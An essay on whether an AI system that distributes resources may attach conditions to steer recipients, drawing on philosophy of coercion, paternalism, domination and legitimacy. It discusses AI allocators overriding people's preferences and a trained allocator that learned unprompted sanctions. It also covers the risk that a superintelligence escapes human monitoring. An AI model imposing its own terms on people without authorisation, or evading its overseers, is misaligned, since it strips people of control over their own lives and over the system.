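# Should an AI that distributes resources use them to steer human behaviour?

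## The question, and the ways a distributor can steer

Anyone who hands out money, goods or services on a large scale has to decide how much each person gets and on what terms. A state pension usually comes with no instructions, but American food stamps buy only food, and in many countries unemployment benefit stops when the recipient stops looking for work. AI systems already do some of the office work behind such schemes, and some of their developers expect them to do far more. An AI system that decides who receives what from a stock of resources it does not own is an *allocator*, or steward. It is *steering* recipients when it sets the terms of a distribution in order to change what they do. The moral question is whether a well-aligned allocator may steer, or should hand out shares without trying to influence what recipients do.

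### Who expects AI systems to hand out resources

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the plainest description of an AI that steers people by distributing resources. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI eventually to become so cheap and broadly capable that the present economy stops making sense, since most people may have little left to contribute to it. The possible replacements he mentions include a large basic income and an economy of AI systems that pass resources on to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately based on human values. He says all of these ideas have many possible problems.

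The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in *All Watched Over* (2026) that such a system would relate to people as a parent does to children, and that this looks rather close to a benevolent dictatorship. He is describing an AI that loves humanity and controls the resources, so his objection does not depend on the AI having bad values.

Most proposals put a government in charge instead. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main ones for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can:

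- Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash.
- Universal basic services: the government gives everyone free services that cover all basic needs, food and housing included.
- Universal basic capital: the government gives people assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI firms, and they live off the dividends.
- Sovereign wealth funds: the government keeps the assets and pays out what they earn.

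These differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital itself, rather than just the income from it. Trammell and Ho describe two extremes. In one, the public lives on yearly gifts from the owners of the robots, which nobody they know of proposes relying on. In the other, each citizen holds a switch that can shut down the machines he or she owns. They compare the dispute to an older one about whether to give poor people cash or food stamps, and whether food stamps should exclude junk food. They observe that hardly anyone wants to limit transfers after AGI to a list of necessities. But even the permissive designs include restrictions. A basic income might come with limits on borrowing against future payments, so that people cannot leave themselves poor later, and basic capital might come with limits on selling.

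An AI system could run any of these schemes, and it could distribute things other than money. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for everyone. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that AI companies are already building mechanisms that decide how much computing power each user gets.

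Governments currently use AI in more modest ways. Suzanne Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) that US states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI to analyse food-stamp cases and flag possible problems. South Africa used an automated system to vet applicants for a relief grant it launched in 2020. The High Court found that system unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In both countries people wrote the rules and the software checks claims against them, whereas an allocator in the full sense would help decide the rules.

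### Why alignment leaves the terms open

An aligned system means well and does what its principals want. Its principals are the people or bodies whose instructions it follows. Neither loyalty to them nor goodwill is enough to determine the terms on which it distributes resources.

An allocator loyal to a ministry will impose attendance conditions on a grant if the ministry wants them, but if the ministry says only "distribute this fairly", the allocator has to choose whether to impose them. The recipients may have no standing to instruct it in either case. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, separates principals from people whose interests the model should weigh without taking their orders. The recipients of a government grant could easily fall into the second group.

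A different difficulty is that two well-meaning allocators could treat the same recipient differently. Under the same document, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life, and also care about the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". These aims seldom conflict seriously in a conversation, because the user can ignore the advice, but they do when the AI controls money. Suppose a recipient gambles away the whole grant on the second of every month. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and that models should, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with the user's own stated long-term goals. An allocator that followed this approach might hold back half the grant until the fifteenth, while one that gave more weight to autonomy would pay in full.

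How a distributor affects behaviour depends heavily on its exact objective, even when that objective is benign. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI that aims to preserve people's power to reach their own goals, with an aversion to inequality in that power. The paper predicts, without a formal proof, that such an AI would generally split a fixed amount equally between two people. Presumably this is because an equal split gives the largest total if each further unit adds less power than the one before. If each unit adds the same power, every split gives the same total, and the aversion to inequality favours an equal one. The AI would favour an unequal split only if each further unit added sharply more power than the one before. By contrast, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025)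 trained an allocator to maximise the total that players took home from a shared-resource game, and it learned to cut off uncooperative players temporarily.

So somebody has to supply the terms, or at least a principle for choosing them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* borrows a requirement from American administrative law, under which a body that delegates a decision must give the delegate an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to "be good" probably doesn't meet that requirement. Giving no instruction doesn't avoid the choice of terms, because the payments are still due on the first of the month, and equal shares with no conditions are also a set of terms.

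### Ten people and 1,000 units

In a hypothetical farming village, an allocator has 1,000 units a month to divide among ten adults. The village depends on irrigation channels that silt up unless people clear them. Here are five rules the allocator might use.

| Rule | What each person receives | What remains open | Where the pressure falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal and unconditional | 100 units | Everything | Nowhere, by design |
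| Labelled | 100 units, under the name "channel-upkeep grant" | Everything; nobody checks | On the recipient's sense of what the money is for |
| Restricted | 100 units that buy only food, rent and medicine | How to spend one's time; which approved goods to buy | On spending |
| Conditional | 100 units for an afternoon's clearing, otherwise nothing | How to spend the money | On one afternoon a month |
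| Adjusted to past conduct | 50 to 150 units, depending on last month's hours of clearing | How to spend the money | On every hour, every month |

An *unconditional transfer* is a payment or good that people receive regardless of what they do and can use however they like. The main argument for it appeals to *neutrality*, the principle that a distributor should not favour one view of the good life over another.

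A *labelled transfer* is an unconditional payment with a stated purpose that nobody enforces. The term comes from a Moroccan programme that gave fathers of school-aged children in poor rural communities a small sum labelled as education support, with no attendance requirement. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015), in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, found large gains in school participation, so a label can have some effect on behaviour. Labelling is a kind of *nudge*, which is a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. Another nudge would be to pay half of each grant into a savings account from which the recipient can withdraw at any time.

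A *restricted transfer* is a benefit that people can spend only on approved things, or that arrives in kind, such as a sack of flour. The restriction affects some people more than others. If a grant of 100 units can be spent only on food, rent and medicine, someone who would have spent at least that much on them anyway loses nothing, because the grant frees up their other money. Someone who would have spent only 70 can use the remaining 30 only for more food, rent or medicine, even though they would rather buy something else.

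With a *conditional transfer*, people get the payment only if they do, or refrain from, something specified. If seven of the ten turn up to clear the channels, 300 units are left over, and the allocator needs a further rule for them. It can save them for next month or split them among the seven, who would then get about 143 each and so would gain when a neighbour stays at home. Enforcement matters as much as wording, because a condition that no one checks is close to a label. *Conditional, unconditional and everything in between* (Baird, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014) places cash programmes on a scale from no conditions, through conditions that officials barely monitor, to conditions backed by checks and penalties.

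The last rule needs some arithmetic. Koster and colleagues used a formula that blends an equal share with a share in proportion to past contributions, and it fits the village:

share = w × (1,000 ÷ 10) + (1 − w) × 1,000 × (own hours ÷ everyone's hours)

The number w runs from 0 to 1 and sets the share of the money that is paid regardless of conduct. Suppose that last month eight people worked five hours each, one worked ten and one did none. With w at one half, the eight get 100 units each, the hard worker gets 150 and the idler 50. With w at 0, the hard worker gets 200 and the idler nothing, and with w at 1 everyone gets 100. If one of the eight had worked a sixth hour with w at one half, he or she would have gained about nine units, all taken from the shares of the others who worked. Because the total is fixed, the rule makes neighbours compete, which a plain condition need not do.

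### Three purposes, and effects that nobody aimed at

The allocator could require an afternoon in the channels for quite different reasons.

It might think the exercise and company would do the recipient good. That is *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts "imposing requirements or conditions" among the clear cases of interference, but it also describes a harder one. A father who doesn't trust his child with money leaves the inheritance to the child's sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. A similar doubt applies to every conditional transfer. A condition takes something from the villagers if they have a claim to the 1,000 units,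 but it may only set the terms of an offer if the units are a gift.

The allocator might instead be trying to protect the farmer downstream, whose field floods when the channels block. A harm or benefit to others from a person's conduct is an *externality*, and preventing a harmful one is not paternalism, even if the condition is unwelcome.

The remaining purpose is to preserve the stock. Suppose the 1,000 units come from a *common pool*, a shared stock that shrinks when people take from it and recovers when they put something back. In the game that Koster and colleagues ran, each unit returned to the pool became 1.4 units. At that rate, if an allocator hands out all 1,000, the ten villagers must return about 714 in total for it to have 1,000 again next month. This purpose overlaps with protecting others, since everybody loses when the pool runs dry, but here the people under pressure are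 also among those protected. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* gives the usual definition of a common-pool resource as one to which access is difficult to control. An allocator controls access completely, which makes it easier to stop free riding but also easier to exclude people.

Real programmes mix their purposes. Trammell and Ho list three standard reasons for giving a good instead of cash: people may choose badly for themselves, their choices may affect others, and bulk provision may be cheaper. The third reason has nothing to do with steering. For example, a village doctor on a salary may cost less than ten separate bills. Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*, concluded that the leading explanations for such programmes are paternalism and "interdependent preferences", which means roughly that the payers mind what the recipients consume. The second explanation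 should be treated with suspicion. A taxpayer who dislikes seeing grant money spent on beer is affected by it in a sense, but if disapproval alone counts as a harm to others, any meddling can pass as protecting third parties.

Terms also have effects that no one wanted. Equal shares may lead some villagers to leave the channels to their neighbours. A rule that pays nothing to people who gave nothing back can trap them, because they then have nothing to return. Paying villagers for an afternoon's clearing may cause *crowding out*, in which a reward or penalty for doing something reduces people's own motivation to do it. Villagers who used to clear the channels unasked may then wait for the money. One financial executive told Blake that stricter checks on food stamps could deter people who legitimately qualify. An allocator is responsible for such side effects once it can foresee them, though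 not in the same way as for steering.

The line is hard to draw for a machine. Koster and colleagues did not instruct their allocator to discipline anyone. They rewarded it for the players' total takings, and sanctions turned out to raise those takings. An AI therefore steers if it picks its terms for their effect on behaviour, and we may not be able to tell whether it does from the wording of its instructions.

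### From human institutions to an AI

Nearly all the evidence on conditions and rewards comes from governments, charities, employers and laboratories in which people set the terms. It applies to an AI distributor only if recipients respond in much the same way whoever sets the terms, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), online workers did a task under the control of either a human or an algorithm. Only human control raised their performance, but it also made them less likely to trust the person in charge with money afterwards. If benefits worked the same way, an AI's conditions would change behaviour less than a caseworker's, but would also damage goodwill less. One experiment about effort at work is weak evidence for that conclusion. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026),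 a review, reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, and that rewards and punishments can shrink the gap, which would make incentives more useful under an AI.

The setting has to be similar as well. A caseworker sees a client only now and then, while an allocator might track every hour in the channels and adjust the grant each month. The South African applicants had a think tank and a campaign group to take their case to court, and an allocator's recipients would need similar help. Above all, people in existing programmes can often turn to wages, relatives or a field of their own, so they lose only part of their income if they refuse a condition. In the economy that Amodei imagines, the allocator's share might be nearly all they have. A trial with a small grant cannot show how much pressure the same condition would put on them then.

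## Incentives as a form of power: arguments about offers, pressure and consent

The simplest defence of paying villagers to clear their irrigation channels is that they can refuse the money. The allocator wants the channels clear, the villager wants 100 units, and the exchange happens only if both agree to it. On this view an incentive is a trade, and the only moral question is whether both sides entered it freely. Paying people to turn up would then be plainly better than fining them for staying at home, and the allocator could attach any conditions it liked as long as recipients could say no.

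Incentives are one way some people get others to do what they want, so they belong with coercion and persuasion as forms of power. The political theorist Ruth Grant argued in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006) that they look ethical when we class them as trade. But a bribe also suits both parties, and we blame the person who offers it as much as the person who takes it.

### Grant's three tests

Grant judges every use of power by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether people respond to it voluntarily, and what it does to the character of those involved. She doesn't think that power is always bad, or that one form of it is always better than another. In a 2012 CFA Institute interview, *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives*, she rejects the usual ranking of persuasion above bargaining and bargaining above coercion, since courts use force to uphold just laws and fraud is a kind of persuasion.

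Grant defines an incentive narrowly. According to a Cato Institute review of her book *Strings Attached*, she means a benefit that is neither the natural result of an action nor a deserved payment for it, and that someone designed to change people's choices. This excludes ordinary wages. The clearing rule is an incentive in Grant's sense, even though one could call the villagers' 100 units a wage for an afternoon's digging. The 1,000 units arrive each month whether anyone digs or not, and the allocator has decided to give shares only to those who do.

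Her favourite example of a bad purpose is the plea bargain, in which a prosecutor offers a lighter charge in return for a guilty plea. Both sides gain, but courts exist to find the truth and punish fittingly, and a plea bargain either gives a guilty person less punishment than he deserves or punishes an innocent one. The clearing rule is meant to keep water flowing and the downstream farmer's field dry, which is a better purpose and one that villagers could defend to one another. The rule would be harder to defend if the 1,000 units came from a fund for disabled people, because a digging requirement would defeat the fund's purpose.

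Grant thinks voluntariness requires more than having a choice. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she remarks that even a mouse in a maze can turn left or right. Garvey (2011), in a review also called *Strings Attached*, explains that Grant borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between merely having options and acting for one's own purposes and being able to explain them. A villager who knows the reasons for the rule and could live without the grant meets that standard. A villager with a bad back has no choice to make and loses 100 units under the rule, so it needs an exemption or a different task for her.

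The effect on character is the most doubtful part. Grant fears that people treated as seekers of rewards become reward seekers, like a child who is paid to mow the lawn and then wants money for washing the dishes. Experiments are needed to test whether rewards have this effect. She also thinks that people feel insulted when incentives replace persuasion, manage them too closely or interfere with their generosity. A villager who has cleared the channels unasked for twenty years might well be insulted. Still, one condition a month is mild compared with the rule that recalculates everyone's share from last month's hours, which is much closer to training rats in a maze.

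Grant's other factors include fairness, exploitation, long-term effects, whether the incentive works, and whether the people offering it are accountable. Fairness counts against a flat requirement of one afternoon, because an afternoon is much harder for a mother of three to give up than for a single man with little to do. The Cato reviewer asks why an incentive that doesn't work should be unethical rather than just useless. In the village, one reason is that even a useless condition uses up people's afternoons and takes money from those who miss them.

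Garvey doubts whether tests that draw on Kant, on consequences and on Aristotle's concern with character can form a coherent whole. Grant accepts the untidiness and denies that any rule of thumb will do. That is tolerable advice for an official deciding a single case, but an allocator that sets terms for millions of people has to weigh the tests against each other somehow, and whoever chooses the weights largely decides the policy.

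### Offers, threats and the baseline

In discussing voluntariness, most philosophers hold that threats coerce and offers do not. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. But the two have the same form. "I'll give you 100 units if you clear the channels" can also be stated as "I'll keep back your 100 units unless you clear the channels". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from the seller of a life-saving drug.

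We tell them apart by comparing the proposal with a *baseline* situation. We take whichever of the proposal's two halves the recipient likes less and ask whether it leaves her worse off than the baseline. In the village, that half is "no clearing, no units", so the answer depends on what the villager would, or should, have had anyway.

Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay began the modern debate, described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, and showed that this can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody may beat the slave at all. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient prefers.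 Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, used the moral baseline in every case. He argued that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he or she has a right to be, and that it coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Wertheimer's version gives definite answers for the village once we specify how much of the money each person has a right to. The table compares the clearing rule with a variant that pays everybody 60 units and adds 40 for clearing.

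| Each villager's rightful share | 100 for clearing, otherwise nothing | 60 for everyone, 40 more for clearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 units | Offer of 100 | Offer of 40 |
| 60 units | Threat to withhold 60, offer of 40 | Offer of 40 |
| 100 units | Threat to withhold 100 | Threat to withhold 40 |

If each of the ten villagers has a right to 100 units, their claims use up all 1,000, and the allocator has nothing left to offer. Any condition it sets is then a threat. If each has a right to only 60, the allocator has 400 units it can use for real offers. An allocator can therefore steer people by offers only with what remains after subtracting everyone's claims from the stock, and the more we think people are entitled to, the less remains.

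Using the statistical baseline might avoid the argument about rights, but it would make the same condition a threat if an allocator added it after two years of unconditional payments and an offer if the allocator set it on the first day. Allocators would then have a reason to impose as many conditions as possible at the start, which can't be right. The moral baseline, however, assumes an answer to much of what is in dispute. People who think everyone has a duty to help with the channels will say that a shirker was never entitled to the full share.

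Other philosophers want to keep morality out of the definition of coercion. They say a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is acting legitimately but still coercing the gunman. On their view a justified condition may still be coercive, whereas on Wertheimer's the justification means it isn't coercive. The disagreement matters less for an allocator than it might seem, because both sides have to ask whether the pressure is justified, though at different stages of the argument.

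### When the allocator is the only source of income

The clearing rule puts much more pressure on some people than on others. A villager whose own field brings in 300 units a month loses a quarter of her income if she refuses, while a landless neighbour loses all of hers. Yet if the money is a gift that nobody has a claim to, under Wertheimer's test it is an offer to both of them, because it gives each more than the allocator owes her, however desperate she is.

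Several philosophers find that hard to accept. The Stanford entry describes David Zimmerman's case of an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for very low pay. If the employer also stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive, because the right comparison is with the life the worker could have had on the mainland. Joan McGregor doesn't think it matters how the imbalance arose. On her account, the stronger party has the power to coerce when the weaker party depends on it, for instance because there is nobody else to deal with, and it can influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil. She considers it coercion if the stronger party takes advantage of this.

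Zimmerman's test gives an uncertain result in the economy Amodei imagines. AI systems that do people's jobs more cheaply leave them dependent, but outcompeting workers isn't obviously the same as stopping them from building boats. McGregor's conditions are much easier to meet, because recipients would have no one else to turn to and their health would depend on the payments. It is less clear that a benevolent allocator would be taking advantage of them, since it keeps no profit. One reasonable test is whether a condition works only because people cannot afford to refuse it. If the landless villager would happily clear channels for 20 units, but the allocator makes her whole income depend on it, the extra pressure comes from her need.

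This is an argument for an unconditional floor. Serena Olsaretti, another of the philosophers who define coercion without moral terms, holds that threats coerce when they would leave people *unacceptably* worse off, measured against an objective list of needs. If 60 units cover food, rent and medicine, a villager can turn down the 40 offered for clearing the channels and still live decently. A floor at that level would also meet most of McGregor's worry, and Wertheimer's too unless people have a right to more than 60. But offering 40 units will probably bring fewer people to the channels than offering 100 would.

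### Power that the allocator never uses

Suppose the allocator has paid every villager 100 units a month for ten years without conditions, but could attach one tomorrow and nobody could stop it. Republican writers on freedom, who belong to a tradition in political thought that treats having a master as the opposite of being free, say that the villagers are already unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. A villager who keeps quiet about the allocator's mistakes for fear of offending it is living under this kind of power, even if the allocator would never take offence.

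So the objection applies even to an allocator that declines to steer. *Friendly AI will still be our master* applies Pettit's idea to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that "benevolence is not enough", since the pets of kind owners are still pets. The philosopher Luck replies, in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, that the right kind of agent wouldn't reduce our freedom. It would give us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. The two sides disagree about whether a reliably good character counts as a limit on power. Republicans would say it does only if the people subject to that power can enforce the limit, and recipients who can't check an allocator's character are in a poor position to rely on it.

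A different reply is that the republican standard is too demanding. Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, published the following year as *Governing the Algorithmic City*, avoids it because he thinks eliminating the possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. He assesses liberty by the *risk* of wrongful interference instead, and adds two separate concerns, that people should relate to each other as equals and that they should together shape the terms of their common life. On that view, a well-aligned allocator with a long record does fairly well on liberty but may still do badly on the other two.

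It is also unclear who the master would be. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) compares his view with Niko Kolodny's rival ideal of having no other individual as one's master. Kiener notes that almost all theorists of coercion likewise assume that a person or group does the coercing, rather than mere circumstances. If an AI is not an individual in the relevant sense, the complaint may be against the people who control it. Lazar thinks that an AI system can itself exercise power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects in ways that its designers and operators could not foresee and control, whether or not it is morally responsible for those decisions. Lazar's view seems the safer assumption here, because a landless villager is just as dependent either way.

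Power over the allocator would help her. A court could guarantee the 60-unit floor so that the allocator couldn't change it, and the villagers could have the right to overturn the allocator's conditions or dismiss it. These protections matter even if the allocator's present terms are perfect.

### Cash for sterilisation

Some proposals pass the baseline test and still look wrong. In *The moral limits of markets*, Michael Sandel (2012) describes a charity that pays $300 to any drug-addicted woman who is willing to be sterilised. *What Money Can't (Shouldn't) Buy* (2018), a blog summary of his work, names the charity as Project Prevention and reports that it also pays for long-term birth control, and that more than 3,000 women have accepted since 1997.

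None of these women has a right to $300 from the charity, so those who refuse lose nothing it owed them. The aim isn't paternalistic either, since the charity wants fewer babies born to addicted mothers. Whether preventing a child's birth protects the child is a separate question. An allocator that cared only about good outcomes and followed Wertheimer's rule could easily adopt a similar programme, funded by whatever remained after everyone had received a fair share.

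Sandel's 1998 lectures, *What Money Can't Buy*, distinguish two objections. The coercion objection is that people in desperate need do not truly consent, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed a starving family. This objection depends on unjust background conditions and would no longer apply if they became fair. The corruption objection is that buying and selling degrade certain things, and it applies to rich and poor alike. In his later book of the same title, Sandel says we corrupt a practice when we "treat it according to a lower norm than is appropriate to it". He thinks the charity's founder treats the women as faulty machines for producing babies, and that those who take the money go along with this view of themselves.

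A common answer to the coercion objection is that withdrawing the offer leaves the women just as poor, with one fewer option. The Cato Institute's *Book Review* makes a similar point about adoption, arguing that the market Sandel opposes in the right to raise children would move money from rich adopters to poor parents. Grant would look at what the charity is paying for. Nobody minds researchers paying poor people to fill in a questionnaire, she says, so need alone can't be what makes an offer wrong. But addiction is a special case, because someone desperate for the next dose may agree today to an operation that she would refuse next week. She can't undo the operation, whereas a missed afternoon at the channels is soon over. That difference gives an allocator reason to be far more cautious about conditions with permanent effects.

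Other critics accept that the case is troubling but deny that corruption explains why. If a wealthy, sober woman who wanted no more children collected $300 for a sterilisation she had already planned, the payment would seem odd rather than wicked. This suggests that the original case is troubling mostly because the women are poor and addicted. Sandel's objection still has some force, though, because people may also be disturbed that the programme singles out a class of women whose children its organisers would rather not see born, and that would remain true if all the women were rich.

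The corruption objection is also awkward for an allocator to apply, because it requires a view of how people ought to value parenthood, their bodies or learning, and a neutral distributor is supposed to take no side on these matters. Sandel says that a transaction can be wrong without deserving a legal ban. This helps somewhat, because the allocator can decline to pay for sterilisation without stopping anyone else from doing so, and it needs much weaker grounds for that than a legislature would need to ban such payments.

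### Who may set the purpose

Project Prevention is a private charity, and people who give away their own money may mostly choose what to encourage with it. Lazar accepts that people acting within a domain that is properly their own can easily show authority. An allocator can't use this defence, because the stock it distributes isn't its own. Even a purpose as sensible as keeping channels clear therefore needs someone with the standing to adopt it.

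The most practical recent proposal is to leave rule-making to those whom a community already recognises as having the right to make rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends public input before anyone adopts rules for an AI, reasons stated in plain language, fixed dates for amendment, and petitions for change that the rule-makers must answer. A village council, rather than the allocator or the company that built it, would adopt the clearing rule and reconsider it each year. The paper uses a sociological idea of legitimacy, in which power is legitimate roughly when people treat it as rightful. Following its advice could show that villagers accept the rule, which is valuable, but people sometimes accept unjust rules.

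Even if an allocator knows more than the people it serves, that doesn't give it the right to rule them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites David Estlund's name for the mistake of thinking otherwise, the "expert/boss fallacy". Joseph Raz's theory of authority is slightly more permissive. It holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. The villagers already have reason to keep the water flowing, so an allocator that can tell which stretch will silt up next might qualify. But Raz limits this to cases in which people can still judge the authority's performance. The villagers can see whether the water flows, but they couldn't check a condition that the allocator defends with a thirty-year forecast of social cohesion.

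Rost sees the same weakness in delegation generally. A parliament can hand decisions to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, assess it and take the power back. A superintelligent AI would understand the parliament far better than the parliament understood the AI. The argument is weaker for an allocator that runs one grant under published rules.

Lazar separates three questions about anyone who governs: what they use power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Aligning an AI with good values answers at most the first. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board. Its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures seem impeccable, but it has no authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. He concludes that authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. *Automatic Authorities* (2024)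 adds that this matters more the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives. An allocator that supplies most of their income would rank near the top on both counts.

Lazar's standards for how rulers use power include transparency, accountability and *resistibility*, meaning that people have reasonable opportunities to resist when other checks fail. A law has to be public to work, since people can't follow rules they don't know about, and the same is true of the clearing condition. A villager can also refuse the condition openly, give up the 100 units and invite others to join her. A payment card that buys only food needs no announcement and leaves her nothing to disobey, because any other purchase fails at the till. Lazar calls this *pre-emptive* governance. In this respect, such a restriction is worse than a condition, although it may look gentler.

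It also matters who interprets the purpose once someone has set it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) considers whether the public, rather than a company, should write the principles that an AI follows. Lazar found that an early version of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models contained overlapping principles with no order of priority, so the model did much of the interpreting itself. A public constitution written in equally general terms would leave an allocator just as much discretion. If voters want to decide whether people can lose their rent money for missing an afternoon's work, they need to settle that question explicitly, because approving a principle such as "fairness" would leave it to the allocator.

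On Lazar's account, even a specific democratic decision isn't enough, because the purpose and procedure must also be acceptable. Seven villagers could vote, for example, to pay only people who attend their church. Lazar's argument also requires authorisation from the people under the power. If a national parliament funds the grant, taxpayers who will never face the condition may greatly outnumber the villagers who will. However, he allows that a grave emergency can justify unaccountable power for a while, so an allocator could presumably pay everyone who fills sandbags tonight and answer for it next week.

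A majority vote also does more to justify a condition that protects other people than one meant for the villagers' own good. The farmer downstream has a claim against flooding whether or not his neighbours agree, so the allocator doesn't need each villager's consent to a condition that protects him. But a villager who voted against a condition meant for their own good has still not consented to it, even though the majority approved.

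## Paternalism, nudges and autonomy: arguments about steering people for their own good

Suppose the recipient who gambles away his grant on the second of every month is one of the ten villagers. He eats badly until the next payment, but he lives alone and owes nobody money, so only he suffers. The allocator could pay him in weekly instalments, put the grant on a card that betting shops can't accept, or pay him only if he attends a clinic. None of these measures would protect anyone else, so the allocator would have to defend them as being for the recipient's own good.

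### Why the allocator might step in

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Nudge* (2008) that people make certain mistakes so regularly that institutions can plan for them. People put off dull tasks, stick with whatever they already have, and care much more about this evening than about next year, and many of them know it. Thaler had earlier helped to design a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save part of their pay rises, because it is easier to give up money that hasn't arrived yet. He and Sunstein wanted institutions to steer people towards choices that are better by those people's own standards while leaving every option open, and they called this libertarian paternalism. Paying a gambler in weekly instalments would fit, provided he could ask for the rest of his money on any day he liked.

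On the twentieth of the month, the gambler is hungry and wishes he had kept some money back. The allocator can't satisfy both that wish and what he wanted on the second, and the later wish seems to have the better claim to represent his interests over the whole month.

The philosopher Sarah Conly goes much further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that when people regularly choose means that defeat their own ends, the state should sometimes simply stop them. She would ban cigarettes because most smokers want a long and healthy life, and a ban serves that aim better than their own choices do. Her argument relies on what smokers already want, not on her view of what they should want. She would allow such a measure only if the conduct really conflicts with the person's long-term ends and the measure works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient one available. By that reasoning,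 instalments the gambler can cancel might be worse than ones he can't, because the people who most need the rule are the most likely to opt out.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that nobody can avoid influencing choices. For example, the manager of a school cafeteria has to put some dish first in the line, and pupils take more of whatever comes first. She could arrange the food to help them eat well, to make the most money, or at random. Choosing at random seems perverse when she knows how to make the children healthier. The allocator likewise has to pay the gambler on some date, so it may as well pick the dates that do him the most good.

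### Mill's reasons for leaving him alone

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. One of his reasons was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, whereas the public relies on general presumptions that may be false or may not fit the case. Mill thought that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. The allocator sees that a man loses 100 units a month betting, but it might not see that all his friends are at the betting shop, or that he took up betting when he gave up drink.

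The evidence in *Nudge* weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. People can know their own feelings perfectly and still misjudge the odds, or break a resolution the day after making it. Mill's claim is more convincing about what people want than about how well they pursue it, and modern paternalists mostly claim to help only with the pursuit. But an observer can't easily tell whether someone is pursuing his goals badly or has different goals. The gambler may be failing to save, or he may think one exciting evening is worth four weeks of bad dinners. His regret on the twentieth is evidence that he is failing to save, though some people regret their hangovers for decades and still don't want to stop drinking. Conly's first condition requires the allocator to settle which explanation is right before it acts.

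Mill's other argument applies even when someone else knows best. He thought people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them, and that a person's own way of arranging his life has value because it is his. Society also learns from what he called experiments in living. If the allocator pays everyone weekly, nobody in the village can learn from what a neighbour does with a whole month's money at once, such as buying a goat.

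These benefits are real, but they are speculative for a gambler who is already going hungry, and he is unlikely to learn much from losing the grant for the fortieth time. Still, Mill would have let him gamble, because the gambler knows the risk. Mill accepted that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is dangerous and wants to take the risk, Mill would allow only a warning.

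### The charge of disrespect

Some philosophers think paternalism is insulting even when it works. Kant described a government that treats its subjects like children as the greatest despotism imaginable. Seana Shiffrin (2000) argued that the wrong lies in the paternalist's motive, which is to replace someone else's judgement with her own on a matter that is properly his to decide. Jonathan Quong (2011) argued that it lies in the negative judgement about the other person's ability to run his life. On these accounts, an allocator would do wrong if it paid the villagers weekly because it didn't trust them, but not if it made the same payments because its own funds arrived weekly, since that reason implies no opinion of them.

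Conly replies that a true belief about someone's limits isn't an insult. Everybody has these limits, including lawmakers, so a rule that binds everybody doesn't treat anyone as inferior. This is a good answer when lawmakers have to live under the law, but a weaker one for an allocator, which doesn't live under its own rule and presumably doesn't share the weakness. The villagers would be one another's equals, but they would all be wards of the allocator. It is less clear whether that should offend them. People don't usually mind that a calculator is better at arithmetic than they are, but the allocator, unlike a calculator, would also overrule them.

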